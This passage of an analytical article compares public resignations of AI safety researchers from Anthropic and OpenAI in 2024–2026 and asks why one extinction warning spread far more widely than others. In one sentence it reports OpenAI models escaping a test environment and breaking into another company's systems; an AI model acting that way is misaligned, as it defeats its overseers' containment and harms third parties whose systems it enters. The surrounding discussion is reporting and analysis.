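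Sharma wrote as if values and pressure were opposed, but in Zarkesh's account the values create part of the pressure. Someone who thinks that Anthropic must win for humanity's sake can weaken a safeguard and feel that they are serving what matters most. Two people could then watch the same decision and disagree about whether anyone had given in to pressure.

Zarkesh thought the belief also made Anthropic too suspicious of its rivals. The company justifies racing by saying it can't trust others to lead, so thinking better of OpenAI would make its own conduct harder to defend. He wanted the companies to trust one another enough to agree on how to slow down. His example of good faith was OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, closely guarded measures of how well a model predicts text. He conceded that OpenAI might favour a limit based on this measure because it would benefit,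 and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. He also wanted Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to talk more, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report of Business Insider's coverage.

Much of this is easier to check than anything in Sharma's letter, but the central claim, that Anthropic may have made the world worse off, is hard to test without knowing how fast OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies would have moved if Anthropic hadn't existed. Zarkesh suspected that he had reasoned badly while working there because he wanted his job to be good for the world. A person who has quit may be just as keen to believe that quitting was right. But Zarkesh gave Anthropic a great deal of credit, including for the training delay, which makes it harder to dismiss him as someone with a grudge.

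### Other departures from Anthropic in early 2026

Some people left Anthropic around the same time as Sharma without protesting. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur said they were leaving to "start something new", and Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, went to OpenAI. VKTR listed them in an article about Sharma that raised doubts about the stability of Anthropic's leadership. Their departures may indicate how easily the company's staff could find other work, but they don't support his complaint.

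The five public resignations differ most in how much detail they gave and who supported them:

| Author | Employer and date | Main charge | Detail given | Public support from staff | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | The company's priorities | Unclear, though Sutskever resigned the same month | 6.1 million |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most | No incident or decision | None reported | Over 10 million |
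| Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising could lead to manipulation of users | One business decision | None reported | No figure (newspaper essay) |
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies are racing towards AI that could kill everyone | A danger and a rough date, but no incident | Hubinger and Marks, in part | Over 150 million |
| Zarkesh | Anthropic, November–December 2026 | Belief in its mission leads Anthropic to race and weaken safeguards | Two policy changes and a history of its strategy | None reported | No figure |

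### Why did Coxon's warning spread so much further?

Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's post had drawn more than 150 million views by 10 September, two days after he published it. By Lichtenberg's figures, Coxon's post had about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's letter. With the better estimate of over ten million views for the letter, the ratio is closer to fifteen to one, which still needs explaining.

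Coxon offered no specific evidence of wrongdoing, so that can't be the explanation. Forlini complained that Coxon gave no proof and no examples that regulators could act on. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", the word critics had used about Sharma. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, since he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. Forlini still saw some value in the post, and suggested that its lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak.

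Coxon's warning was clear, even though it was short of evidence. He said what might happen, roughly when, and which companies were to blame, and a reader could repeat all of it in a sentence. Sharma, by contrast, wrote about a series of crises and a difficulty he shared with everyone else. Coxon also started giving interviews the day he resigned, while Sharma went silent.

Seniority doesn't explain the difference either. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and later a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

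Support from colleagues is a better explanation. The warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the replies more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before. The person in charge of the work who says there is no plan yet is much harder to dismiss than a former employee, whom people can call disgruntled.

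It is unknown how many views Hubinger's reply added to Coxon's post. The post passed 90 million views in less than 24 hours, and Hubinger replied within that time. Nobody seems to have published a view count from just before his reply, so the post might have reached a huge audience without it.

Events over the summer had also made people more willing to listen. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Forlini thought this gave the public a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Sharma had no comparable incident to point to in February.

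Lichtenberg put more weight on a wider change in opinion. He said talk of human extinction had long been outside the Overton window, the range of views that people in politics can safely express, and that anger about data centres helped to move the window. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Governors from both parties, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, had moved to pause or restrict data centres.

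This fits the order of events, since Sharma wrote when public opinion was just starting to turn and Coxon wrote after it had hardened. But people can resent higher electricity bills without believing that AI will kill them. Lichtenberg also called Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which may overstate the effect of public mood. Leike said that one company had neglected safety, whereas Coxon said that everyone might die by the end of the decade, which would have drawn more readers in any year.

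Lichtenberg's other explanation was that attention attracts more attention, as in an availability cascade. He also described a related process, the information cascade, in which people stop relying on their own judgement because so many others have already decided. Suppose people decide one after another whether to take a warning seriously, and each has a private hunch that is slightly better than a coin toss. If the first two take it seriously, a third person whose hunch points the other way can reasonably go along with them, since two hunches are better than one. The same reasoning applies to everyone who follows, so a hundred people would agree on the basis of only two people's hunches. If the first two had happened to doubt the warning, everyone else could just as reasonably have ignored it.

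If something like this happened in September, part of Coxon's advantage was luck, such as who shared his post in the first hour. This is hard to test, though, because almost any post that spreads widely looks like a cascade afterwards. The model also describes what people come to believe, and many of those 150 million views may have changed nobody's mind.

There are too few cases to measure how much each of these causes contributed. The best direct evidence is for the effect of Hubinger's reply, because reporters and politicians reacted to his words as well as Coxon's. The public mood probably made the reaction larger.

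### What followed

Lichtenberg found no response to the earlier warnings, including Sharma's, as quick or as bipartisan as the response to Coxon's post. Within about 48 hours of the post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

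Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that month, as Reason reported in November, but it has not become law. Coxon may have helped the effort, but he did not start it.

According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the chief executives of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown in the following days, which drew more attention to the subject. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that the affair might complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, but the shares began trading in November.

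Coxon's minimum request, an agreement between the companies, was harder to get than publicity. Nearly three months later, Zarkesh was still explaining why the companies would struggle to agree on any way to slow down together.
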